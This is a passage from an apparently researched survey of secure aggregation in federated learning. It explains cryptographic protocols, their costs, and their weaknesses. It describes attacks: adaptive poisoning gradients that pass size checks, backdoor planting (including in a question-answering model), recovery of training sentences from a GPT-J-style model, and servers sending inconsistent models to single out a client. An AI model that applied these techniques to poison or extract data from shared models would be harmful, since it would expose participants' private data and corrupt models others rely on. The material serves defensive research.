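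The dot product gᵢ · g₀ multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and ‖g‖ is the length of a gradient g. The fraction is the *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The server weights each gradient by its score, so a gradient that points away from the server's gradient g₀ gets zero weight. The server also checks that no client submitted a gradient longer than g₀.

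Packing complicates this calculation. Mai and colleagues use the lists (2, −1, 4, 5, 6, 3) and (1, 2, 0, 3, −2, 1) as an example, with two entries in each polynomial. A direct calculation on packed shares would give the server the partial results 0, 15 and −9, although it needs only their sum, 6. Since the server knows its own gradient, it would learn a lot about the client's from many partial results. The clients therefore split their shares of the partial results again and combine the pieces, so that the server can rebuild only the sum.

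At the end of a round, the server has the weighted sum and one score per client. With 1,000 clients, it gets 1,000 scores, whereas BREA would reveal 499,500 pairwise distances.

Mai and colleagues tested what happens when 30% of clients send random numbers instead of gradients. With plain averaging, accuracy fell from 98% to 32% on MNIST's handwritten digits and from 76% to 13% on CIFAR-10's photographs. With RFLPA, it fell from 96% to 95% on MNIST and from 74% to 69% on CIFAR-10. BREA was about as robust, though slightly less accurate. Without attackers, RFLPA reduced accuracy by 2.8 to 4.4 percentage points on average, depending on the data.

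Random numbers are easy to recognise, however, so these results are weak evidence about careful attackers. RFLPA also needs clean data that resembles the clients' data, which may be hard to collect for the kinds of data people want to keep private. Every client receives the server's gradient before sending its own, so a dishonest client knows which direction gets a high score.

### Proving that a gradient is small

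A dishonest client can gain influence by multiplying its gradient by 100. Many systems prevent this by limiting the gradient's size. The *L∞ norm* of a gradient is its largest entry, ignoring signs, and the *L2 norm* is its length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The gradient (3, −4) has an L∞ norm of 4 and an L2 norm of 5. Limiting only the L∞ norm is a weak check, because a gradient with a million entries of 1 has an L∞ norm of 1 but an L2 norm of 1,000.

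A limit on the gradient's length alone also fails, because the arithmetic is modular. Modulo 32, the square of 8 is 64, which equals 0, so the gradient (8, 8, 8) would appear to have length 0. Systems that limit the length therefore also have to limit each entry, so that the squares cannot wrap around.

Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *EIFFeL*, let the server choose almost any condition, as long as everyone knows it and the participants can check it with additions and multiplications. A round works like this when up to m clients may be dishonest:

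1. Each client computes its gradient and a zero-knowledge proof that it satisfies the condition.
2. It splits both among the other clients by Shamir's method, with a threshold of m + 1 and Feldman's check.
3. The other clients verify the proof on their shares, and the server combines their answers.
4. The clients add up their shares of the gradients that passed, and the server rebuilds the sum.

To make the proof, a client evaluates the condition step by step and shares a polynomial that encodes the results of all the multiplications. The verifiers compare their shares at one random point. If the condition has M multiplications and all arithmetic is modulo a prime p, a false proof passes with probability at most (2M − 2)/p. With a million multiplications and a 64-bit prime, that is less than one in four trillion.

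This kind of proof assumes honest verifiers, but in EIFFeL the verifiers are clients, some of whom may lie. The server can handle this because any m + 1 clients hold enough shares to do the verification. It uses a method from error-correcting codes to find the right polynomial even if m of the answers are false, provided that there are more than 3m clients, the same bound as in the Byzantine generals problem. The server can therefore exclude the bad gradients and complete the round. If it could detect bad gradients but not exclude them, one dishonest client could stop every round.

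EIFFeL protects honest clients' gradients even if the server cheats to learn them. But Roy Chowdhury and colleagues assume an honest server for the correctness of the check, reasoning that a server has no reason to accept a bad gradient. They also assume that every honest gradient satisfies the condition. Because the condition is public, a client can check whether its data makes its gradient too large, and if so it has no reason to take part. An honest hospital with unusual patients might therefore drop out, while an attacker could keep its gradient within the limit.

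In a test with 100 clients, ten of them attackers, EIFFeL trained a model on MNIST that was as accurate as one trained without attackers, at 2.4 seconds per round. Larger models are a problem because every client sends shares of its whole gradient to all the others. The traffic per client also grows with the square of the number of clients.

In RoFL (Hidde Lycklama and colleagues, 2023) and ACORN (Bell and colleagues), the client sends the gradient to the server in hidden form instead of splitting it, together with a proof that its entries are within a limit. In RoFL, the client commits to every entry separately and proves that each one is within the limit. In ACORN, the client makes one 256-bit commitment to the whole gradient. It then proves that every entry of the committed gradient lies between −B and B, and that this gradient is the same as the hidden one the server received.

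The ACORN proof uses random combinations of the gradient's entries. If one entry is far too large, a random combination will probably be too large as well, so the client can prove that a few combinations are small enough instead of proving it for a million entries. Bell and colleagues add steps that make this approximate check exact. The size of the proof grows only with the logarithm of the gradient's length.

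The clients must also prove that their masks cancel. Individual proofs would take too many resources, so in ACORN-detect the clients prove it jointly, without contacting each other. If the proof fails, the server abandons the round. ACORN-robust can also identify and exclude dishonest clients, but its privacy proof assumes that the server follows the protocol, while ACORN-detect's holds even if the server is malicious.

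Bell and colleagues compared how much data each client must send and receive in two settings, one with 100 clients and gradients of 10,000 entries, the other with 1,000 clients and gradients of 262,144 entries. In both, up to 5% of clients may drop out and up to 5% may be dishonest.

| | 100 clients | 1,000 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient without protection | 31 KB | 705 KB |
| Sparse masking protocol of 2020, no size check | 45 KB | 1,030 KB |
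| ACORN-detect | 47 KB | 1,032 KB |
| ACORN-robust | 365 KB | 1,350 KB |
| RoFL | over 2 MB | over 51 MB |
| EIFFeL | 94 MB | 240 GB |

Bell and colleagues extrapolated the smaller RoFL figure and the larger EIFFeL figure from other measurements. ACORN-detect adds almost no traffic, but a client needs just under 80 seconds of computing on an ordinary laptop to prove that 250,000 entries lie within a 16-bit limit. A phone would probably take longer.

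### Two servers

Clients can do much less work when there are two servers that don't collude. Each client splits its gradient into two shares that add up to it and sends one to each server, and the servers jointly check the gradient's size. *AlphaFL* (Jiang, Zarezadeh and colleagues, 2025) is a system of this kind, designed for the case where one server may cheat.

A cheating server could change the sum by changing its share. To prevent this, every shared number comes with a tag, which is the number multiplied by a secret key. The servers hold shares of the key, the number and the tag. Suppose the key is 3, the number is 5 and the arithmetic is modulo 11. The tag is then 15 mod 11, which is 4. If a server alters its share to turn the 5 into a 6, the tag must rise by 3 to match. The server knows only its share of the key, so with a realistically large modulus it has almost no chance of guessing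 the right change.

AlphaFL has two versions with different assumptions about dishonest clients:

- In the faster version, either some clients or one server may be dishonest, but not both. The client makes the tags itself, so it knows the whole key and could pass it to a dishonest server.
- In the slower version, a dishonest server may work together with any number of clients. The client and the servers compute the tags jointly, and the client never learns the key.

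For 40 clients with gradients of 100,000 entries, the faster version took 7 seconds and sent 3 gigabytes in total, while the slower one took 111 seconds and sent 129 gigabytes. With four clients and gradients of 62,000 entries, the two versions took 0.6 and 7.8 seconds, while RoFL took more than half an hour. These times exclude work that the servers can do in advance, and Jiang and colleagues ran everything on one machine with a simulated fast network. RoFL needs only one server and sent less data.

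Clients in AlphaFL share each entry of a gradient as 32 separate bits, so an entry cannot exceed the limit on its size. The servers compute the limit on a gradient's length from the clients' own gradients, without learning that limit or which gradients they reject. In Elsa, an earlier two-server system, the servers reveal whether each gradient passed, so an attacker could narrow down the length limit by submitting gradients of different lengths.

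Jiang and colleagues set the limit at the average length of the clients' gradients, although other researchers had recommended the median. A few very long gradients can raise the average, and they leave the best choice of limit to further research. As in EIFFeL, the sum excludes an honest client's gradient if it is unusually long. The system protects the sum from corruption, but any participant can make the servers abort a round, so it does not guarantee that the round will produce a sum.

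### A committee of phones

*DisAgg* moves the work of adding up shares from the servers to a small group of clients, the aggregators. Each of the other clients splits its whole gradient into shares for the aggregators, and each aggregator adds up the shares it receives and sends the total to the server. The clients need no masks, and the server does little work. With 100,000 clients and gradients of 100,000 entries, a round took less than a quarter of the time of a leading masking protocol.

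With a million clients and a million entries, each aggregator would have to download more than 12 gigabytes in the fastest configuration. A larger committee with more entries packed into each share would reduce this to about 269 megabytes.

DisAgg assumes much less dishonesty than AlphaFL does. Its server follows the protocol but is curious, a limited fraction of clients may pool what they see, and some may drop out. Colluding aggregators learn nothing about a gradient, however much computing power they have, as long as their number stays below a threshold. To stop the server from picking its accomplices as aggregators, the clients would need to choose aggregators using a trusted source of random numbers.

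DisAgg does little to stop a dishonest dealer. Its sharing procedure produces no commitments to check the shares against, and it doesn't limit the size of a gradient. The server reconstructs the sum from the first shares to arrive, using only as many as it needs to determine the polynomial, so a single false total from an aggregator would corrupt the result. DisAgg therefore offers privacy but no guarantee that the sum is correct, much like the 2017 protocol for phones.

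### Commitments that the aggregator can open

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (September 2026) lets outsiders check the aggregator's work, but the aggregator sees every gradient. Each client scales its gradient to a standard length, publishes a Pedersen commitment to every entry, and gives the aggregator the gradient and the random numbers used in the commitments.

The aggregator computes the cosine similarity between each gradient and the average of all of them, drops the gradients that fall below a threshold and combines the rest. It then proves in zero knowledge that it applied these steps correctly to every gradient clients submitted before the deadline. Public verifiers and other clients don't learn the gradients, how many the aggregator rejected or which clients sent the rejected ones. This keeps attackers from learning how close they came to the threshold.

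The guarantee does not cover clients who collude with the aggregator, because the aggregator could show them any gradient. The design deliberately leaves out secure aggregation, so a hospital would have to trust the aggregator with everything its gradient reveals about its patients.

In tests with common attacks, the method lost less than 4% accuracy on average, and the proofs took minutes. The proofs do not show whether the published rule detects a particular harmful gradient. The design also assumes that at most half of the clients are malicious.

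### What a gradient within the limits can still do

Size limits help against crude attacks. Sun and colleagues, in a study cited by Bell and colleagues, found them effective against an attacker who sends a greatly enlarged gradient to replace the model with a manipulated one. Virat Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that a size limit is enough to protect real deployments against attacks that aim to reduce the model's overall performance.

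Choi, Rachuri and colleagues (2025) reported much less reassuring results in *SLVR*. They simulated 100 clients with unequal data, ten of them malicious, over 500 rounds of training. In simple attacks, the malicious clients added noise to their gradients, reversed the signs or trained on false labels. In the *adaptive* attack, the malicious clients knew the rule for accepting gradients and looked for the most harmful gradient that would still pass. The table gives the accuracy of the finished model.

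| Check | CIFAR-10, added noise | CIFAR-10, adaptive attack | MNIST, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length limit based on the clients' gradients | 77.8% | 21.8% | 88.3% |
| Length limit based on public data | 78.4% | 12.2% | 45.4% |
| Limited distance from a gradient on public data | 77.1% | 29.1% | 96.5% |
| Cosine similarity to the previous round's update | 77.0% | 22.1% | 86.3% |
| SLVR's test on other clients' data | 77.2% | 73.3% | 97.4% |

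Under the adaptive attack, a model protected by a length limit based on public data did barely better on CIFAR-10 than random guessing, which is right 10% of the time. Every malicious gradient that the server accepted was within the limit, and a flawless zero-knowledge proof would have confirmed that. All the checks looked about equally good against the noise attack, so testing only simple attacks, as Mai and colleagues did for RFLPA, can give a false sense of security.

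The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Shejwalkar and colleagues considered services with huge numbers of phones, where an attacker controls only a tiny fraction of the participants. Ten attackers among 100 clients would be a very large share for a keyboard app, but one dishonest hospital in a federation of ten is the same share. A size limit that is good enough for the keyboard app may therefore be useless for the hospitals. Choi and colleagues' attackers did not know the honest clients' gradients, and an attacker who sees those gradients before submitting its own can do even more harm.

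An attacker may also try to plant a *backdoor*, which makes the model fail on certain inputs while working well in general. Bell and colleagues report that size limits restrict such attacks but are "not a silver bullet". Backdoors for rare inputs are especially hard to stop because few honest clients have data that would correct the model. Jiang and colleagues point to findings that a strong attacker can maintain such a backdoor for a long time by occasionally making its gradients less aggressive.

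*No Vandalism* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) criticises tests that check only the length or direction of the whole gradient, because an attacker can use *projected gradient descent* to train a harmful model while repeatedly pulling it back into the permitted region. Its system applies several tests to each layer of the network separately, and each client proves in zero knowledge that it has passed. The tests use the previous global model as the reference, so the server needs no clean data. The system did well against this attack in the paper's experiments, but its tests still check whether values fall within a permitted range, and an attacker can adapt to any published rule.

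SLVR judges a gradient by its effect on the model rather than by its own values. Each client secret-shares a random sample of its training data among several computing nodes, most of which must be honest. The nodes apply each client's gradient to the model and measure whether the result is more accurate on other clients' samples. They work only on shares, so they don't see the gradients or the data, or learn which gradients they have left out.

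Dishonest clients can supply misleading samples, so for each test the nodes use samples from 2m + 1 clients, where m is the number of malicious clients, and ignore the most extreme scores. In the experiments, malicious clients could set the scores from their own samples to any value. With 20 malicious clients out of 100, the model still reached 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 1,000 rounds.

This protection requires clients to hand over shares of real training data, which a hospital may not be allowed to do even if no node can read the data. It also requires a good estimate of the number of attackers, because the nodes discard that many gradients in every round. The experiments covered only attacks that lower overall accuracy. A backdoor for rare inputs would hardly change the accuracy on a small sample of ordinary examples, so a gradient that contains a backdoor could score as well as an honest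 one.

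## 2021 to 2026: What the sum of gradients still reveals

Secure aggregation leaves the sum of gradients visible, and that sum reveals something about the clients' data even if every share is valid and every client computes its gradient honestly.

Cryptographers prove a secure aggregation protocol private by comparing it with an imaginary trusted person who adds up all the gradients and announces only the total. The protocol is private if nobody learns more from it than from that announcement. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) point out in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* that such a proof does not limit what the total reveals. If three clients each submit a whole number from 0 to 10, a total of 10 could come from 66 combinations, but a total of 30 is possible only if each submitted 10.

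Egger and Bitar, for example, write their privacy condition as

I(g₁, …, gₙ; O | D, s) = 0.

In this condition, I measures how much one thing reveals about another, g₁ to gₙ are the gradients, O is everything the server observes, D is the list of distances, and s is the final sum. The condition treats everything to the right of the bar as already known. The protocol meets it exactly, but the server still learns all the distances.

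### Hiding one gradient among ninety

Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, measured how well other clients' gradients hide one client's gradient. In their test, the server follows the protocol and knows that a client sent one of two particular gradients. It sees the sum for one round and must decide which one the client sent.

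The server treats the other clients' gradients as noise and simulates clients with similar data to learn what this noise usually looks like. To decide which of two candidate gradients is in the sum, it subtracts each one and picks the candidate whose remainder looks more like that noise.

Of 100 clients, 60, 70 or 90 took part in the round. On census records, with a model of only 210 parameters, the server could keep both kinds of error as low as 0.5% at the same time. Going from 60 clients to 90 barely changed the results. On handwritten digits, with 7,850 parameters, the server made even fewer errors.

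Larger models are harder to hide because each entry of the gradient gives the server another small hint. Ngo and colleagues estimate that the two most distinguishable gradients a client could send are at least

2 · √(d/n)

standard deviations of the noise apart, where d is the number of entries and n the number of other clients. To bring this down to 1, a model with a million parameters would need four million other clients.

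In the earlier example with 300 clients and 99 colluders, the sum contains at least 102 honest gradients. Each is hidden among 101 others, so with a million entries the distance is about 199. Doubling the number of honest clients would reduce it only to about 140.

The test favoured the server in one respect, because the server knew both candidate gradients exactly, and Ngo and colleagues chose the pair that was easiest to tell apart among thousands of simulated gradients. A real server that suspects a certain patient's record is in a hospital's data would not know the hospital's exact gradient. The test favoured the clients in other respects, because their data were independent and the server saw only the first round.

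Institutions can run a similar test on results they plan to release. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) describes a test for medical data that compares how well the released result fits donors who contributed to it and donors who did not.

### Sentences recovered by another client

Recovering data from a sum is harder than telling two gradients apart, but Shrikanth and colleagues did it as an ordinary client that follows the protocol. Each client receives the model before and after a round, so it can calculate the average gradient and subtract its own contribution. The attacker then generates candidate sentences, keeps those whose gradients match the remainder, and subtracts their gradients too, which makes the other sentences easier to find.

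When four other clients held 32 short sentences each, the attacker recovered 51 of the 128 sentences in the first pass and 100 after seven more, without accepting any false ones.

Recovery falls towards zero as the sum includes much more text, but the number of clients supplying that text matters little. With 512 very short sentences, the attacker recovered 43.2% when 64 clients held eight each, and 40.8% when four clients held 128 each. A guaranteed minimum of 102 honest clients therefore helps against this attack mainly by adding text.

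The attack works fully only on language models with a particular internal structure, such as GPT-J. It also does worse on long texts. With sentences of up to 96 tokens (words or pieces of words), a third of those it accepted were wrong.

These results weaken the argument in *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026) that the sum obscures individual contributions as soon as more than two clients take part. But the paper's system also adds noise to the gradients, and noise did stop Shrikanth and colleagues' attack.

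A malicious server can also use what it learns from the sum to attack the model. In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), the server extracts enough from the sum to reconstruct data and plant a backdoor in a question-answering model. Secure aggregation does not prevent the server from altering the final model.

### Different models for different clients

The guarantee of 102 honest gradients does not cover what those gradients contain. Clients compute them from a model that the server sends, and Pasquini and colleagues showed that a malicious server can exploit this by sending the real model to one target client and an altered one to everyone else. The altered model produces a gradient of zero whatever data a client has, so the sum equals the target's gradient.

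During the attack, all the shares are consistent, the masks cancel, and the clients sign the same list of survivors. The attack would work with any number of clients, even if a trusted party computed the sum. Pasquini and colleagues therefore write that secure aggregation gives a "false sense of security" against such a server.

The other clients could notice that their gradients are entirely zero. A subtler version suppresses only a few entries in their gradients, two in the experiment. These do not stand out because gradients often contain many zeros late in training. The server prepares the target's model so that these entries react to a particular picture, and the sum then shows whether the target trained on it. On three collections of small images, the server was right about 99% of the time for batches of up to 128 pictures. Its errors were false alarms caused by similar pictures.

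Pasquini and colleagues discuss several remedies:

- Clients with an all-zero gradient can refuse to continue. The target is then left with too few others to reach the threshold, and the server gets no sum. This does not stop the subtler version.
- Each client can sign a hash of the model it received and compare it with the others' hashes. This can require an extra exchange with the server.
- Clients can generate their common masks from both the secret they share and the model they received. Suppose clients 1 and 2 would normally both get the mask 7. If they received different models, client 1 might add 7 while client 2 subtracts 12, and the sum comes out as noise. This needs no extra exchange.

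The last two remedies work only if clients know each other's genuine keys. They also fail if the server sends every client the same altered model, and they do not suit systems where clients are supposed to train on different versions of the model, as in many asynchronous systems.

Clients can also inspect the model itself for signs of tampering. *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes a statistical test of the parameters that clients run before training. Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues (2025), in *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning*, object that in some systems each client receives only part of the model and cannot inspect the rest. The server could instead prove cryptographically that it computed the model correctly, but they think this takes a lot of computation.

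### Entries with only one contributor

Suimon and colleagues' own remedy deals with *sparse* gradients, in which most entries are zero. If three clients submit (3, 0, 0), (5, 0, 4) and (2, 0, 0), the sum is (10, 0, 4). All three clients contributed to the 10, but only client 2 contributed to the 4, so that entry is client 2's exact value.

The sum of gradients can expose one client's contribution without any attack. In some language models, one part of the gradient has a row for each word in the vocabulary, and a client's row for a word is zero unless the word occurs in its text. If only one of 102 honest clients used a rare word, the sum contains that client's row unchanged. A malicious server can also alter the model to produce entries that only one client contributes to.

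The remedy applies the threshold to each entry separately. It builds on *Flamingo*, whose decryptors help the server unmask the sum. Each client adds an extra mask only to its non-zero entries and tells the server which entries these are. The decryptors remove the extra masks from an entry only if enough clients contributed to it. With a threshold of two, the server in the example would learn the 10 but not the 4. If the server misreports who contributed, the decryptors' masks do not match those in the sum, and the entry stays hidden.

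Colluding clients can falsely report non-zero entries, so the threshold must increase by the number of colluders. To guarantee 102 honest contributions to an entry with 99 colluders, the decryptors must require 201.

The server now learns which entries of each client's gradient are non-zero, and this pattern alone can reveal properties of the client's data. Suimon and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

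### What noise adds

*Differential privacy* limits what anyone can learn from a result, including the sum. Suppose A and B are two sets of gradients that differ in only one client's contribution. A method M for computing the result is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(A) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(B) ∈ S] + δ.

If ε (epsilon) is 0.1 and δ (delta) is negligible, one client's contribution can make any outcome at most about 11% more likely. To ensure this, clients first shorten any gradient longer than a limit C (*clipping*), and someone then adds enough random noise to mask a change of size C.

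In Ngo and colleagues' test, an ε of 1 with negligible δ would guarantee that a server with equal rates of both errors is wrong at least 27% of the time. An ε of 5 would allow error rates as low as 0.7%, though a real attacker may do much worse. Without noise, the sum of the census gradients did not satisfy even an ε of 7 unless δ was above 0.1. Del Pozzo and colleagues aim for a δ of 0.00001.

In Shrikanth and colleagues' experiments, every level of noise they tried cut the number of recovered sentences from 100 to zero, but clipping alone had no effect.

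A client's privacy loss grows with every round it takes part in. Del Pozzo and colleagues measure this loss with a variant of the definition, in which the loss over T rounds is proportional to T · C²/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each entry. Keeping the total loss the same over four times as many rounds therefore requires doubling σ. Secure aggregation does not track cumulative loss in this way, although *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) describes how a server can infer properties of a single client's data from the sums of several rounds.

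### Who adds the noise, and what it costs

If the server adds the noise after computing the sum, a malicious server can leave it out. Clients can avoid this by adding the noise themselves before masking their gradients. If each client adds enough to protect its gradient on its own, the sum has more noise than necessary. Secure aggregation lets them add much less, because only the sum needs protection. With 100 clients, each can add noise with a standard deviation of σ/10 to give the sum noise with a standard deviation of σ.

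To see how this affects the model, suppose the gradient has a million entries and σ equals the clipping limit C. The table compares the length of the noise in the average gradient with C, the greatest length the average can have without noise.

| Clients | Clients split the noise | Each client protects itself alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 times C | 316 times C |
| 100 | 10 times C | 100 times C |
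| 10,000 | 0.1 times C | 10 times C |

Training can tolerate some noise that is larger in norm than the gradient, because the noise points in a random direction each round and partly cancels out over time. Even so, ten hospitals lose far more accuracy from the noise than a keyboard app with thousands of phones in each round.

Splitting the noise also lets a dishonest client cheat by leaving out its part. With 99 colluders among 300 clients, the 102 honest gradients must contain enough noise by themselves, so each client has to add σ/√102, about a tenth of σ. If all 300 take part honestly, the sum contains 71% more noise than it needs.

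Noise also limits the damage from Pasquini and colleagues' attack. Clients whose gradients the server forced to zero still add noise, so the server sees only a noisy version of the target's gradient. But it knows that anything it learns comes from the target, not just from someone in the group.

### Noise in every partial sum

A minimum group size does not protect a client if the server or an aggregator sees two sums that differ only by that client's gradient. In the earlier example, the gradients of clients 1, 2 and 3 add up to 10, and those of clients 1 and 2 add up to 8. Subtracting gives client 3's gradient, 2. The same subtraction works for sums over hundreds of clients.

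In Del Pozzo and colleagues' system, several aggregators each add up the gradients of one group of clients, then exchange these sums to build the model. Noise added only to the final total would not protect the group sums, which the aggregators would already have seen. The clients therefore add noise before masking, so every group sum contains the full amount.

Noise alone is not enough if groups overlap. If two sums differ by only one client, an aggregator can subtract one from the other to cancel the noise of the clients they share, which leaves a single gradient with only that client's small part of the noise. A public shuffling rule therefore assigns each client to exactly one group per round. A Byzantine aggregator might still try to unmask two slightly different sums for its own group, so each unmasking requires shares from enough aggregators that, by quorum intersection, at least one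 honest aggregator would have to help with both. Honest aggregators help only once, so the second unmasking fails.

Del Pozzo and colleagues measured accuracy on handwritten digits and small photographs. Larger groups gave more accurate models at the same level of privacy, but tolerating more Byzantine aggregators required more noise and reduced accuracy. Under strict privacy limits, their system was more accurate than an earlier protocol that also splits the noise among clients. Their system favors rarely included clients, so each client takes part in fewer rounds and needs less noise.

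## 2021 to 2026: Clients that send bad shares to block the sum

Noise and minimum group sizes limit what the server can learn about clients. But a client can also attack the server by dealing inconsistent shares. In the 2017 masking protocol, one incorrectly reconstructed seed ruins the whole sum.

Joo, Hong and Shin (2026) point out in *TIERSECAGG* that firmware bugs, memory faults and devices that have lost track of the current round produce the same bad shares as a malicious client.

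### Dealer or recipient?

Suppose client 3 shares its seed, 8, using the line 8 + 3x modulo 11 and a threshold of two. Clients 1 and 2 should receive 0 and 3. At the end of the round, client 1 submits 0 and client 2 submits 5, so the server reconstructs the seed as 2 · 0 − 5, which is 6 modulo 11, instead of 8. Either client 3 sent a 5, or client 2 received a 3 and changed it. The server relayed the share in encrypted form, so it cannot tell which client lied.

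Spare shares, meaning those beyond the threshold, help against recipients who lie. With 300 clients and a threshold of 201, the server can correct up to 49 false shares of a secret if every client responds. Correcting a false share takes two spare shares, and each dropout removes one, so after 99 dropouts the server cannot correct any. Spare shares may be useless against a dishonest dealer, because the dealer can send every recipient a random number.

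The server also can't simply leave client 3 out of the sum. In the earlier example with gradients 3, 5 and 2, the server needs client 3's common masks, 4 and 9, to correct the sum of the other two gradients. If it also obtained client 3's own mask, it could read client 3's gradient. If accusing a client of cheating let the server obtain both kinds of mask, it could therefore falsely accuse honest clients and read their gradients too.

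### Authentic shares that do not fit together

Authenticating shares exposes anyone who changes them later, but a dishonest dealer can authenticate bad shares too. Suppose client A sends participants 1, 2 and 3 the shares 8, 0 and 4, each with a tag computed from a key that only A and the recipient know. All three tags are valid, but they show only that A sent these shares, not that the points (1, 8), (2, 0) and (3, 4) lie on one line.

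Joo and colleagues deal with this problem in a two-level system. Devices send their contributions to regional aggregators called *edges*, and each edge reports one result per model entry to a central server. The edge adds a random mask to its result and splits the masked number among all the edges by Shamir's method. The masks cancel when the server adds up the results. As long as the masks are truly random and the server does not collude with any edge, the server cannot learn the individual results, however much computing power it has.

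To check the shares without commitments, the server waits until every edge has sent out its shares, then publishes a random number χ. Each edge multiplies the share it received from the first dealer by χ, the share from the second by χ², and so on, and announces the total. If every dealer's shares lie on a polynomial of the right degree, the announced totals do too.

With A's shares 8, 0 and 4, client B's shares 10, 5 and 0, and χ = 2, the three totals are 1, 9 and 8 modulo 11. If they lay on a line, the third would be 6, so somebody has cheated. The server must choose χ after the clients have sent their shares, because if A and B were both dishonest and knew that χ would be 2, B could send participant 3 a 5 instead of a 0, which would make the third total 6. If the server chooses χ from a large enough set, such errors have a negligible chance of cancelling out.

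A failed check shows that some dealer cheated, but not which one. In the basic version the server abandons the round, so one dealer who keeps cheating can stop training. Joo and colleagues therefore suggest a fallback in which the server decodes each dealer's shares separately. An honest dealer's shares can always be decoded if fewer than a quarter of the edges cheat, even if an equal number of other edges drop out. This means that a system with four edges cannot correct for any cheating edge, and one with five to seven edges can correct for only one. If decoding fails, the dealer must have cheated, and the server excludes it. Joo and colleagues did not include this fallback in their experiments.

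An edge can also share a false result consistently. The check then passes, and only the edge's weight in the total limits the damage.

### Detecting the error and giving up

A server with spare shares can also rebuild a secret from two different groups of shares and compare the results. With A's shares the results differ, which reveals an error but not its source.

The clients' joint proof in Bell and colleagues' ACORN-detect serves the same purpose. Each client commits to the total mask it added to its gradient, and the proof compares the product of these commitments with the sum of the masks the server rebuilt. If a bad share caused the server to reconstruct a wrong seed, the two do not match, and the server abandons the round.

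*Armadillo* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2025) identifies a mistake in this protocol. A client may upload its masked gradient and then lose its connection before it answers the server's last question. The server has already decided to count that gradient but lacks part of the proof, so the check fails even though everyone was honest. *Armadillo* fixes this by collecting the proof in a separate exchange with the clients, before the server decides whose gradients count, which raises the number of exchanges to seven.

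Giving up on a round is tolerable if cheating is rare and groups are small. Suppose 1% of all clients send bad shares and the server picks clients at random. A round with 100 clients then has a 37% chance of including no cheating clients. With 1,000 clients, only about one round in 23,000 would produce a sum.

### Excluding the cheat

ACORN-robust can still complete a round when some clients cheat. It relies on each pair of neighbours deriving their common mask from two random seeds, one from each neighbour. Each client sends the server a commitment to every seed it contributes, then secret-shares the seed among its neighbours with Feldman's check.

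The client sends the commitments for that check to the server, which compares them with the earlier commitment and disqualifies the client if they disagree. The server also uses them to work out what each recipient's share should match, and passes this on to the recipients. A dealer cannot give recipients different versions of the commitments because they all depend on the server's copy.

Neighbours must also form identical commitments to their common mask. If at least one is honest, the server can detect a mismatch and exclude the dishonest one. Two dishonest neighbours could agree on a false mask, so clients must commit to their seeds' shares before they learn who their neighbours are. The server then searches for cheats repeatedly, and the number of repetitions grows with the logarithm of the number of clients.

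Clients that cheat count toward the same limit as clients that drop out. If the protocol can tolerate losing 10% of the clients and 5% cheat, only another 5% can drop out. Raising the limit means each client must transfer more data. In the earlier comparison with 1,000 clients, each client would transfer 14 megabytes instead of 1.35 if up to a third could cheat and another third could drop out.

The server also has to check every sharing. In *Armadillo*, Ma and colleagues estimate that with 1,000 clients this takes about 1.8 million elliptic-curve operations and ten minutes. Elsewhere they put 1.6 million such operations at 40 seconds, so the actual time is uncertain.

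The bigger weakness, as in the masking example, is that the server collects both kinds of mask to remove a cheating client's contribution, so a dishonest server could accuse honest clients and read their gradients. This is why Bell and colleagues' privacy proof assumes a server that follows the protocol. Ma and colleagues note that the server could be required to supply evidence with each accusation, but this would take more communication.

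### Encryption instead of common masks

*Armadillo* avoids common masks, so the server can drop a client without learning anything about its mask. Each client encrypts its gradient x as

y = A · s + e + Δ · x (mod q).

Here A and Δ are public, s is the client's random key, and e is a small random error. Adding several clients' encrypted gradients gives an encryption of the sum of the gradients, whose key is the sum of the clients' keys.

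Take the gradients 3, 5 and 2 again, with A = 150, Δ = 32 and q = 1009.

| | Gradient | Key | Error | Encrypted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 138 |
| Client 2 | 5 | 20 | −2 | 131 |
| Client 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 667 |

The encrypted values add up to 936 and the keys to 31. The server subtracts 150 · 31, which is 614 modulo 1009, and gets 322. Dividing by 32 gives 10.06, and rounding to 10 removes the errors. To exclude client 3, the server adds only 138 and 131 and asks for the sum of the other two keys, 27, so it never needs client 3's key. The same calculation then gives 7.97, which rounds to 8.

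In the real system, A is a large table of numbers and each key has 256 numbers, however long the gradient is. Recovering the key from y is the *learning with errors* problem, a lattice problem that should resist quantum computers. Clients therefore need to share only the short key, and only with a committee of *decryptors*, as in *Flamingo*.

Stevens, Skalka and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Differentially Private Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning*, had already used masks of this kind and added up the short keys among the clients. The errors also served as the noise for differential privacy. For 500 clients with gradients of 20,000 entries, the server's work took a few seconds, compared with several minutes under the 2017 protocol.

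Bell and colleagues criticise the claim that adding up the keys securely reveals nothing about the individual keys, because the sum itself reveals something about them. The server can also work out the sum of the errors. The security proofs of *Armadillo* and of Bell and colleagues' own lattice-based protocol account for this, and need errors only about 1.4 times as large as usual.

### Three exchanges

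One sum in *Armadillo* takes three exchanges with the server:

1. **Upload.** Each client sends its encrypted gradient and an encrypted share of its key for each decryptor. It commits to its key, its errors, its gradient and every share, and proves that they fit together.
2. **Complaints.** The server rejects clients whose proofs fail and forwards the other clients' shares. Each decryptor decrypts its shares, checks them against the commitments, and sends the server evidence of any that are wrong.
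3. **Decryption.** The server names the clients against whom it has valid evidence. The decryptors add up the shares of the remaining clients and send their totals. The server corrects any false totals, rebuilds the sum of the keys and decrypts the sum of the gradients.

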